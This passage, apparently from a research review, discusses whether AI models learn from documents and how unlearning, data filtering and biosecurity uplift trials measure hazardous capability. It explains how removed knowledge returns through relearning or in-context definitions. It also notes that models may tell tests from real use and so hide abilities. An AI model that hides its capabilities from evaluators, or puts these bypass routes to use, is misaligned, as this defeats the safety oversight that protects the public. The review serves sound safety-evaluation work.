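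The two strongest models often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly, then tested the output and corrected the generator. When the researchers prohibited such generators, GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. So the models succeeded largely by converting an unfamiliar task into one they already knew how to do. They still had to learn how the target language worked, since a generator based on a misunderstanding would produce broken code. Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved far more Brainfuck problems than the two it had solved when it had the documentation but could not test anything.

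The researchers then tried to pass the strategy on to weaker models, either as written advice alone or with a small library of working Python code that contained no solutions. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each model solved.

| Model | No help | Written advice | Advice and code library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |

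The written advice made almost no difference, much as the explanations in the Kalamang grammar book helped little. But the advice only briefly described a general approach, and a detailed manual might help more. The library helped two of the models enormously because it did part of the work for them, but Haiku 4.5 still could not use it.

### Structures that a model represents but cannot use

A model can also take in new information from its prompt without being able to apply it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, showed this with words arranged on an invisible grid. Here is a small version of such a grid:

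| | | |
|---|---|---|
| spoon | cloud | tiger |
| piano | brick | lemon |
| glove | river | candle |

Each square of a grid holds a word, but the model sees only a long list of words produced by moving at random between neighbouring squares, such as "spoon, piano, brick, cloud, tiger". It then sees a few pairs that follow a rule, such as spoon → glove and cloud → river, and has to complete the pair that starts with "tiger". The rule is to move two squares down, so the answer is "candle". The model can't copy this answer, because "tiger" and "candle" are never next to each other in the list. It has to work out the layout, then the rule, and combine them.

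Lepori and colleagues used lines as well as grids, with 16 or 25 words, and first tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights. As the models read the list, their internal representations of neighbouring words became more alike, until the distances between representations roughly matched the distances on the grid. In that sense the models had learned the layout, but they did badly when they had to use it, scoring about 40% at best, on the smaller grid. Some of the scores for one-step rules are also less impressive than they look, since a model could get about a third of the grid questions right by picking any word that had appeared next to the one in question.

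The models did much better when the prompt gave each word's coordinates. Some then scored above 75% on the smaller grid, so learning the rule from the pairs was not their main difficulty. Even predicting the next word in the list became harder when a few formatting tokens separated the list from the answer, although the models represented the layout just as well. Lepori and colleagues conclude that such representations are largely inert, meaning that the model forms them but can't readily use them for a different task.

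Reasoning models did somewhat better. Some of the four tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could often apply the one-step and two-step rules to words on a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models scored nearly perfectly when the prompt stated the layout. They could usually recognise that the words formed a grid when asked to describe the pattern, though this is easier than knowing where every word belongs. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may have overcome the problem. Still, the experiment separates two abilities that CL-bench combines in a single score. The reasoning models could apply a structure stated in the prompt, but they struggled to use one they had to infer.

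### Which new material models learn well

Models now learn best from explicit rules that they can find and apply one at a time. On the CL-bench tasks about regulations, every model solved more than 29% and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Giving legal advice was much harder because it required the model to weigh evidence and work out which principles applied. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 percentage points lower on legal advice than on regulations. The law was new to the models in both cases, so novelty alone does not determine how hard a document is to learn from.

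Results for procedures are mixed. Models did considerably better at organising workflows than at tasks based on instructional procedures. Most solved fewer than 15% of the tasks involving new mathematical systems, perhaps because a proof requires applying many unfamiliar definitions together without error. All the models also scored lower when prompts were longer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than 20 points lower on the longest prompts than on the shortest.

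Models are weakest overall at learning from raw data, but their scores vary with the type of task. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its average for the whole benchmark, but only 16.8% of those based on observational records. Most models scored below 11% in simulated environments. Laws may be easier to spot in experimental data because experiments vary one thing at a time. The raw-data category also has the longest prompts, at 16,700 tokens on average, so its difficulty may come partly from prompt length.

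Models, or at least smaller ones, also struggle with documents that rely on images. *CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 3,443 questions about maps, figures, financial reports and scientific papers, and the best overall score was 0.28 out of 1. The model that was best at finding evidence in the images and learning new knowledge from them was not the best at applying newly supplied facts, so these abilities don't necessarily improve together.

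Unfamiliar notation is very hard for a model to get right on the first attempt, but much easier for a strong model that can test its work. CL-bench doesn't let models run anything or see whether a step worked, so its scores are a poor guide to tasks where a model has both a document and a quick, reliable way to check its work.

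## What happens when hazardous knowledge is kept out of training and supplied in context?

Developers can keep a subject out of a model's weights by filtering it from the training data, or try to remove it after training by unlearning. Neither method prevents a user from supplying the same information in the prompt.

### Restoring a removed concept

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this is a basic flaw in using removal to control what a model can do. They illustrate it with a model that knows six features (ears, eyes, a tail, large size, stripes and galloping) and defines three animals in terms of them:

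| Animal | Definition |
|---|---|
| Cat | Has ears, eyes and a tail |
| Tiger | A cat that is big and striped |
| Zebra | Big and striped, and gallops |

Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model to stop it from reasoning about tigers. The model still has the concept of a cat, and it still has "big" and "striped" because it needs them for zebras. A user can therefore define "tiger", or a made-up word, as a big, striped cat, and the model can answer questions about tigers again. The developer could also remove stripes, but then the model would get worse at reasoning about zebras.

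Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". If *M* is the original model, *M̂* is the model after the removal and *X̂* is the removed material, they claim that

*M*(*X̂*) ≈ *M̂*(prompt + *X̂*)

With the right prompt, a model that has undergone unlearning responds to the removed material much as the original model did. The claim also applies to filtering training data. Unlearning can't remove knowledge more thoroughly than never training on it, and even a model that had never read about tigers could follow a definition of a tiger in its prompt.

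The paper argues this without reporting an experiment. Much depends on how close the two sides of the formula are. The definition of a tiger is one sentence that combines three things the model already knows, whereas a technical skill may involve hundreds of facts and many steps that have to happen in the right order. The low scores on CL-bench suggest that having all the material in the prompt is often not enough. Shumailov and colleagues concede that models can't perfectly solve some tasks from a description alone. The user also has to know or find the missing definition, and someone who can describe exactly what the developer removed may need the model less.

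### What filtering removes

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment on this question. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data, and for the others they removed documents on areas of biology that could be relevant to biological weapons.

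The strict filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version worked the same way in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and let many through, so only about 5% were removed.

The researchers tested what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public test with four options per question. The questions are harmless, but experts chose them as a proxy because knowing the answers should correlate with knowing more dangerous things. The test is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw the options without the question.

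O'Brien and colleagues therefore set aside the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing them, which left 868. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The tester instead measures how probable the model finds each answer on its own and counts the most probable one as its choice. These were the closed-book results:

| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
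|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 questions that models could answer from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Options never shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

When the models could not compare the answer options, the filtered ones did about as well as guessing. On the 868 harder questions, filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge. Much of a filtered model's 40% score in the first row comes from badly written options, so that row alone would overstate how much the model still knows.

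A closed-book failure can also mean that a model is unfamiliar with the question format. To check this, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and the one with the milder filter extra training on nearly 100,000 documents of multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about 2 points on the harder questions. The gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points, so the filtered model did worse because it lacked the knowledge.

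However, even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model of similar size, scored 72.4% on the full test, almost 20 points higher. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a small model from learning facts it would otherwise have partly learned. It is weaker evidence about a frontier model, which is trained on far more text and might infer some of the missing facts from the text that remains.

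### Giving the filtered models the missing text

The researchers then tested whether the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from biology papers of the kind the filter was meant to catch. The models answered the questions with and without the abstracts, and the filtered models did well with them. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights but had not removed the models' ability to use them when a user supplied them.

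This result supports Shumailov and colleagues, but only in the easiest case. O'Brien and colleagues wanted questions that would be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. A model can answer such a question by finding the right sentence in the abstract and matching it to one of the options. The result therefore shows that the models could look up an answer, not that they acquired a skill.

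Some questions may have been harder than the researchers' description suggests, because Claude was instructed to write challenging ones that required deep understanding and background knowledge. But Claude was also told that the paper had to contain the answer, so even a hard question tested whether the model understood a passage, not whether it could carry out a procedure. The models' size is another reason for caution, since the small models that Niu, Zhao and colleagues tested were far better at looking up facts than at applying new rules.

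Suppose a developer removes every text about beekeeping from a model's training data. A user pastes in an abstract reporting that an invented mite treatment works best at 12°C, then asks for that temperature. The answer "12°C" doesn't show whether the model could help someone run a hive. The user could test that by pasting in a beekeeping manual and describing a sick colony whose symptoms don't match any single passage. O'Brien and colleagues ran the first kind of test but not the second.

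They also point out that when a model can find a text with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model probably offers little uplift. This argument is convincing for lookup, since anyone with the abstract already has the answer. It would be less convincing if the model could do something with the text that the person could not, but this test was not designed to measure that.

A different safeguard, which disrupts how a model internally processes the subject, did lower open-book scores, but no safeguard in the study withstood every combination of attacks.

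### Was the knowledge ever gone?

Testers can be fairly confident that a filtered model lacked the knowledge to begin with, but they can't assume this of a model that has been through unlearning, because it did learn the material at some point. If that model answers correctly after receiving some related text, it may have learned the answer from the text, or the text may have helped it retrieve knowledge that was still in its weights.

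Researchers separate these possibilities by supplying text that neither contains the answer nor lets the model work it out. If the score still rises, the knowledge must have been in the weights. Most of these experiments supply the text through further training rather than in the prompt, but the reasoning is the same.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the Harry Potter books and related material, then applied an unlearning method. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model named Hermione Granger before unlearning and answered "Emily" afterwards. The researchers then trained it on excerpts from which they had removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The model again gave the right name, which it could not have learned from those excerpts.

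They took care over this because an earlier study had used the first three Harry Potter books as training text, and those books contained the answers to some of the test questions. They also repeated the experiment with invented authors, whose book titles no model could guess. One author had supposedly written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning, the model gave the second title as "Tensor Law", but it recovered the correct title after training on text that mentioned only the first.

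In both experiments, the missing words came back more than 70% of the time after light unlearning. Longer unlearning made recovery harder, but it may have either removed more of the knowledge or only made it harder to access. Hu and colleagues think that text in the prompt might work similarly, but they did not test this.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned the idea into a general test. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from what they would have been if the organisation had been founded in 1949. In symbols, with *Y* as the true answer, θ as the original weights and *U* as the unlearning process, the weights after unlearning must carry no information about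 the answer:

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

Nobody can directly measure how much knowledge remains in a model's weights after unlearning, so researchers estimate it using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They apply unlearning to all the facts, retrain the model on four-fifths of them and test it on the rest. The retraining facts don't reveal the tested ones, so any recovery on the tested fifth must come from knowledge still in the weights.

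The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. For facts from the model's original training, retraining restored accuracy to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining, provided that unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge retraining recovered, because it includes lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge had only been hidden. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, for example, 88% of that would be 52.8%, or about 79% of the original's lead over guessing.

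Recovery was less complete for random birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model shortly before unlearning. Deeb and Roger therefore warn that testing unlearning on recently taught facts may make it look more effective than it is.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that rewording a question, or putting five examples before it, could raise an unlearned model's accuracy more than tenfold. Neither change would normally supply the missing answer, so this looks like recall. But accuracy can rise that much only if it starts below 10%, and guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model giving answers in the expected form again.

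The inference works in only one direction, because a score that doesn't rise could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the supplied text was the wrong kind to bring it back, as with Vasudeva and colleagues' small model. If the supplied text contains the answer, a higher score doesn't show whether the knowledge was already in the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues applied a similar check to their own models by training them further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. This quickly undid a safeguard they had added to the unfiltered model after training, but did not improve the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The safeguard had suppressed knowledge that the filtered models never had. An unlearned model is therefore poorly suited to testing in-context learning, and a pair of models trained with and without the material is better.

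### Skills that survive filtering

The biology tests mostly ask for facts. An October 2026 report from the Chinese developer Moonshot suggests that filtering works less well on a skill, in this case exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company noticed this ability growing as it trained its new model. Moonshot traced the growth to security-related text in a middle stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Before releasing the weights, the company removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

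On Moonshot's own test, a version trained with the security material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the material therefore reduced the gain over Kimi K3 from about 57 points to about 48, leaving roughly five-sixths of it. If the security material had been the main cause of the improvement, removing it should have had a much larger effect, unless the general coding tasks made up for the loss.

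To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand what the program does, and ordinary coding practice teaches that. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024), a post that accompanied Roger's paper with Deeb, lists two things that removing information cannot prevent. A model can still relearn the information from its context, and it can apply permitted knowledge to a forbidden purpose. Roger's example of the second is a model that helps students with cybersecurity competitions, which will know much of what a criminal would want from it. In the animal example, Kimi K3.1 Pro still knew about cats, size and stripes, and may have worked out most of what a tiger is without a definition.

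But Moonshot's figures can't show how much of the skill the model rebuilt in this way. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so the removal did not affect K3's original training data. Anything K3 learned about security from that data was still in the weights, and the new model may have recalled it. The filter may also have missed some material. The test supplied the program's source code and a short hint, so the model didn't have to rely on memory alone. Separating general ability from recall would require a model trained without security material from the start.

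Facts are plausibly easier to filter than skills. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their filter worked because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents. The ability to analyse a program, however, comes from training on a huge amount of code, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model's ability to program.

A study of a different kind of model gives some idea of how much general ability can make up for missing data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict missing parts of protein sequences, much as a language model predicts words. Some were trained without viral proteins. One test compared the models' predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, those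 trained without viral proteins improved on viral proteins only 36% as much as the others, with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. On other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

The filtered models got better at viral proteins without ever training on them, but by much less than the unfiltered models. This can't be compared directly with the five-sixths for Kimi K3.1 Pro, since the tests have little in common and the Kimi filter covered only the later stages of training. The result presumably depends on how closely the missing subject resembles the remaining training data, and code that exploits a flaw is probably more like other code than viral proteins are like other proteins.

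Filtering also reduced performance more in larger protein models, because the unfiltered models improved so much with size. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies of language models that found the same trend. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models may therefore widen as models grow. Larger models also tend to be better at learning from their prompts, which could narrow the gap for a user who has the right documents. When the researchers trained the filtered protein models further on the missing sequences, the models recovered almost all of the lost performance. That required changing the weights, however, and the researchers did not test whether supplying material in a prompt could do the same.

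## What do current uplift evaluations measure?

Before releasing a model, a developer may ask it questions about a hazardous subject, set it longer tasks with tools, or measure how much it helps people. Any of these can show that the model is useful. To find out whether the model learned something from a document, the developer also has to know which documents the model had and what it could do without them.

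### Questions without documents

Both company reports and outside research use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). In the format used in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the model must select all the true ones and no others. Random guessing would succeed at most one time in 16, compared with one in four on WMDP-Bio, so a good score owes little to luck. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, according to the system card Anthropic published with the model in September 2026. Human experts averaged about 0.22.

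The experts could spend 15 to 30 minutes on each question and consult anything except language models and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues gave the models they tested only the question. A high score is therefore good evidence of parametric knowledge and the reasoning needed to apply it, but little evidence of learning, because the prompt contains almost nothing to learn from.

A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge to answer or may refuse to. Anthropic ran several of its tests on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide a dangerous ability. Even a model that lacks the knowledge might answer correctly when given the right text in its prompt, as the filtered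 models in *Deep Ignorance* did.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, separate knowledge from two other things that affect how dangerous a model is. Their framework scores what the model knows, how well it resists repeated attempts to make it disclose hazardous material, and how usable its answers are when it complies. The knowledge score comes from four-option questions and uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that takes the difficulty of each question into account. In its simplest form, the probability *p* of a correct answer depends on the gap between the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty *b*:

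ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = θ − *b*

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Unlike a raw percentage, the ability estimate is higher when the same score comes from a harder set of questions.

Jin and colleagues tested 12 commercial models from four families, released over 41 months, on chemistry and biology. Knowledge rose within every family, but resistance improved only in some. The correlations between the scores for knowledge, resistance and usable answers were only 0.33 to 0.56, so a model's knowledge score predicts the other two poorly. The scores for usable answers are less reliable than the knowledge scores because they were assigned by another model, which graded about 18 points more harshly, on a 100-point scale, than three human experts.

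FUSE doesn't separate recall from in-context learning. Jin and colleagues describe the knowledge score as an upper limit on what a model would recall in an open-ended answer, since the answer options make questions easier. But it isn't an upper limit on what a user could get by pasting in a paper the model has never seen. The usability score doesn't separate the two either, because it rates an answer the same way whether the content came from the weights or the prompt.

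### Tasks with search and other tools

Giving a model a search tool makes a test more realistic but harder to interpret. Suppose a tester asks the model why one pipe of an old church organ keeps sounding. The model might remember the fault from training, find a forum post that describes it, or read the builder's manual and work out the cause. All three could lead to the same answer. A record of the pages it opened would rule out some possibilities, but a model can open a manual and still answer from memory.

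Anthropic's system cards for Mythos 5.1 and for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describe both tests of models alone and exercises with people, who generally used versions of the models with web search and research tools. The table lists the main evaluations and what Anthropic compared the results with.

| Evaluation | Who does the work | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions (VCT) | Model | Average score of experts |
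| Long-form virology tasks | Model | A fixed score of 0.80 |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Model | 57 human participants |
| Expert review of hazardous scenarios | Experts with the model | A rating scale |
| Protecting a crop from an imaginary disease | Biologists with the model | Plant specialists with the model |
| Chemistry trial (Mythos 5 only) | Seven chemists with the model | Three chemists with only the internet |

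The table does not compare the same model's performance with and without a particular document. The long-form tasks show why a change in a single score is hard to attribute. On one of them, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, slightly less than two earlier models, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's answers were shorter and left out small steps that earned marks, so its lower score probably had nothing to do with knowledge or learning.

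The RNA task may come closest to testing learning, because Anthropic calls it a "black-box" challenge, which implies that participants don't know in advance how a sequence determines its effect. A companion task tests whether a model can predict the properties of new viral shells better than specialised protein models can. Anthropic says this task draws on both knowledge of the field and skill in machine learning. A model could therefore succeed by writing a program that finds the pattern in the data, and much of the learning would then happen in the program rather than in the model's context window.

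In the expert reviews, specialists rated uplift from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, the rating for saving an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. This scale measures how much the model adds to easily available documents, which is the right baseline for uplift. But a model could score a 4 either by recalling an obscure paper from its training data or by inferring something from a document in its context.

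Some of the reviewers' comments are better evidence about mechanism than their ratings. They found Mythos 5 very good at mastering published literature and poor at coming up with anything beyond it. The chemists also found it especially useful for following standard laboratory procedures, which sounds like in-context learning, though a model may well know standard procedures from training. They couldn't easily check where its figures came from, because it presented quantities with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them from other values or made them up. They could tell only by recalculating them.

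The crop exercise tests whether a model can make up for missing expertise. Teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. With Mythos 5, two of three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with plant specialists. With Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, although the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart. These are small differences among five or six teams. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how the generalists would have done without it. Graders estimated that the plans made with Mythos 5 would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days, but the exercise didn't measure this.

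Anthropic still relies on such estimates. The system card for its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, describes a similar exercise about viruses that infect bacteria (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Graders estimated that the teams' reports would take 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with an earlier model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was highly capable of supporting literature review but poor at judging which technical details mattered. This is consistent with the model being better at finding and summarising documents than at applying them, but the exercise did not test these abilities separately.

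Anthropic's controlled uplift trials give more direct evidence, although they are small. In the chemistry trial, Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group, which had three members. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) covers a trial in which participants wrote virology protocols. These averaged 4.3 critical failures with the model and 11.6 with only the internet, according to a summary in jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*.

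OpenAI and Google DeepMind also define the risk by what a model adds, not by how it does so. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. According to its *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI applied the matching safeguards to its 2025 agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent had reached the threshold. In its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (2025), Google DeepMind likewise looks for scenarios in which a model could provide "meaningful uplift". Some developers did much less testing. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* counted at least ten chemical and biological evaluations for Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek R1.

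Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so its newer tests focus on whether the models can replace rare experts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) calls for new tests and for larger tests with human participants. Two larger trials, both from organisations that don't develop the models, came out in February 2026. They studied novices using models from 2025.

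### A trial on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues measured how well novices did on eight sets of biology tasks, with language models or with only the internet. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. They worked on longer tasks that required coding. Each stayed in one condition and usually did just one task. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

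Participants in the model condition could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They also had Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. The other participants could use ordinary websites but had to avoid AI tools, including the AI summaries above Google's search results.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate overall (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds, not of percentages. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. The table shows average scores on four of the tests, where 1 is a perfect score.

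| Test | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions (VCT) | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Questions about human pathogens | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| A programming task on DNA fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Long-form virology tasks | 0.582 | 0.534 |

The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. The experts scored 0.222 on virology questions.

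A model alone often scored higher than novices who had access to several models. On molecular biology questions, for example, a model alone scored 0.492, while novices with models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, which covers practical tasks in biological research, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people weren't using the models as effectively as they could have.

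The models' own scores on these questions came from prompts without examples or documents, so this part of the study was in effect a closed-book test. If a model can score 0.492 from its weights, recall is enough to explain why a novice with that model scores 0.253, though the novices may also have pasted in papers and learned something from the models' reading of them.

The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with models scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps more on open-ended problems. Searching the web could also have raised the novices' scores. The researchers stopped collecting data on this test early because a few participants found some of its questions online, but the result is still poor evidence that the novices learned.

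The long-form virology tasks are the most relevant to supplied documents, because everyone who attempted them received the published paper behind the task. Models produced no measurable uplift on these tasks. Zhang and colleagues think this is because people only had to read the paper instead of searching the literature. If they are right, part of the uplift on other tasks came from finding or recalling information, and models had less to add once people had the right document.

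That explanation is plausible but unproven. Participants' backgrounds alone can't explain the difference, since people with similar backgrounds gained a great deal from models on the DNA programming task. However, no group attempted the long-form tasks without the paper, so we don't know how much uplift the models would have provided without it. The researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help. The models didn't automatically receive the paper either, so the result is not an open-book test of the models and doesn't show that they were unable to learn from the paper.

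Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study most often rated explaining concepts and retrieving information as the most useful kinds of help from the models. But an analysis of their written answers found that access to models made people much more likely to correct a major error, and had no significant effect on how often they did research or explained something independently. Correcting errors may therefore have contributed more to the uplift than participants realised. However, a model can spot an error in a draft either because it remembers the right figure or because it has compared the draft with a document.

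### A trial in a laboratory

In the other trial, people carried out hands-on procedures. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use only the internet (76) or the internet and language models (77). Most were undergraduates. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

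The participants worked alone on five proxy tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

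The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the filters that normally block hazardous requests were off. Before random assignment, all participants had four hours of training in using language models, including exercises on giving them documents. The control group's devices and network blocked the models.

The primary outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Very few people in either group managed it.

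| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio | *P* (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, participants who completed the study | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The first row compares five people who succeeded in one group with four in the other, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. So the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, or they could have more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

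The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. The model group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the analysis of all participants. Its members also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

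After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis. It estimated that models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that they helped at all was 85.5%. This analysis makes better use of the data than the primary outcome does, but it deserves less weight because the researchers hadn't planned it from the start.

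### Why the results differ

The choice of models is unlikely to explain the difference, because both trials relied mainly on models from the first half of 2025. Refusals can't explain it either, because they were less of an obstacle in the laboratory, where the safety filters were off, and about 90% of participants in the computer-based trial showed no sign of trouble with safeguards.

Chance could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the central tasks by 4.16, about 23% of the model group, or 17 people, would have succeeded. Only four did, and a success rate of 23% is well outside the confidence interval. The laboratory trial is therefore reasonable evidence against an effect as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found, but not against a doubling.

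A more likely reason is that the laboratory tasks required more than correct answers. In the computer-based trial, participants only had to give a correct answer, which they could often copy from the model. Participants in the laboratory also needed steady hands, clean technique and the ability to tell whether cells looked healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because these skills are easier to learn by watching. Participants could retry a task as often as they liked, but the primary outcome required success at all three central tasks within eight weeks.

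The questions may also have helped the novices in the computer-based trial, because an expert had already identified the problem, described it in technical language and often supplied the possible answers. The laboratory participants had to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know how to follow it up. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

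Low usage doesn't seem to explain the small effect. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and the heaviest users were not significantly more successful at cell culture. Participants may have needed more skill at prompting, as Hong and colleagues suggest, or the models may have lacked the knowledge that would have helped.

Newer models would probably do better, so neither trial gives a good estimate of the uplift available in late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work is more likely to last than either trial's result.

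### What the control group can and cannot show

Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between groups to the models, and the comparison is fair because both groups have internet access. The total effect of model access may be what matters to a developer deciding whether a model needs more safeguards, because the immediate risk is about the same whether the help came from the model's memory or from a document.

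Both groups could use the same public documents, but they may have used different ones. In the laboratory trial, the model group searched the internet less than the control group. A model might also find a paper that people in the control group could have read but never came across. The measured effect therefore includes what the models recalled, what they found, and what they learned from material that they or their users supplied.

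This can be written more exactly. Let *S*(1, *D*) be the success rate of people who have a model and access to a set of documents *D*, and *S*(0, *D*) the success rate of people who have only the documents. With *D* as the public internet, a trial estimates

uplift = *S*(1, *D*) − *S*(0, *D*)

If a user also has a document *x* that is not in *D*, such as an unpublished manual, the relevant quantity is

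uplift with the new document = *S*(1, *D* + *x*) − *S*(0, *D* + *x*)

Knowing the first difference doesn't reveal the second, because neither term in the second appears in the first.

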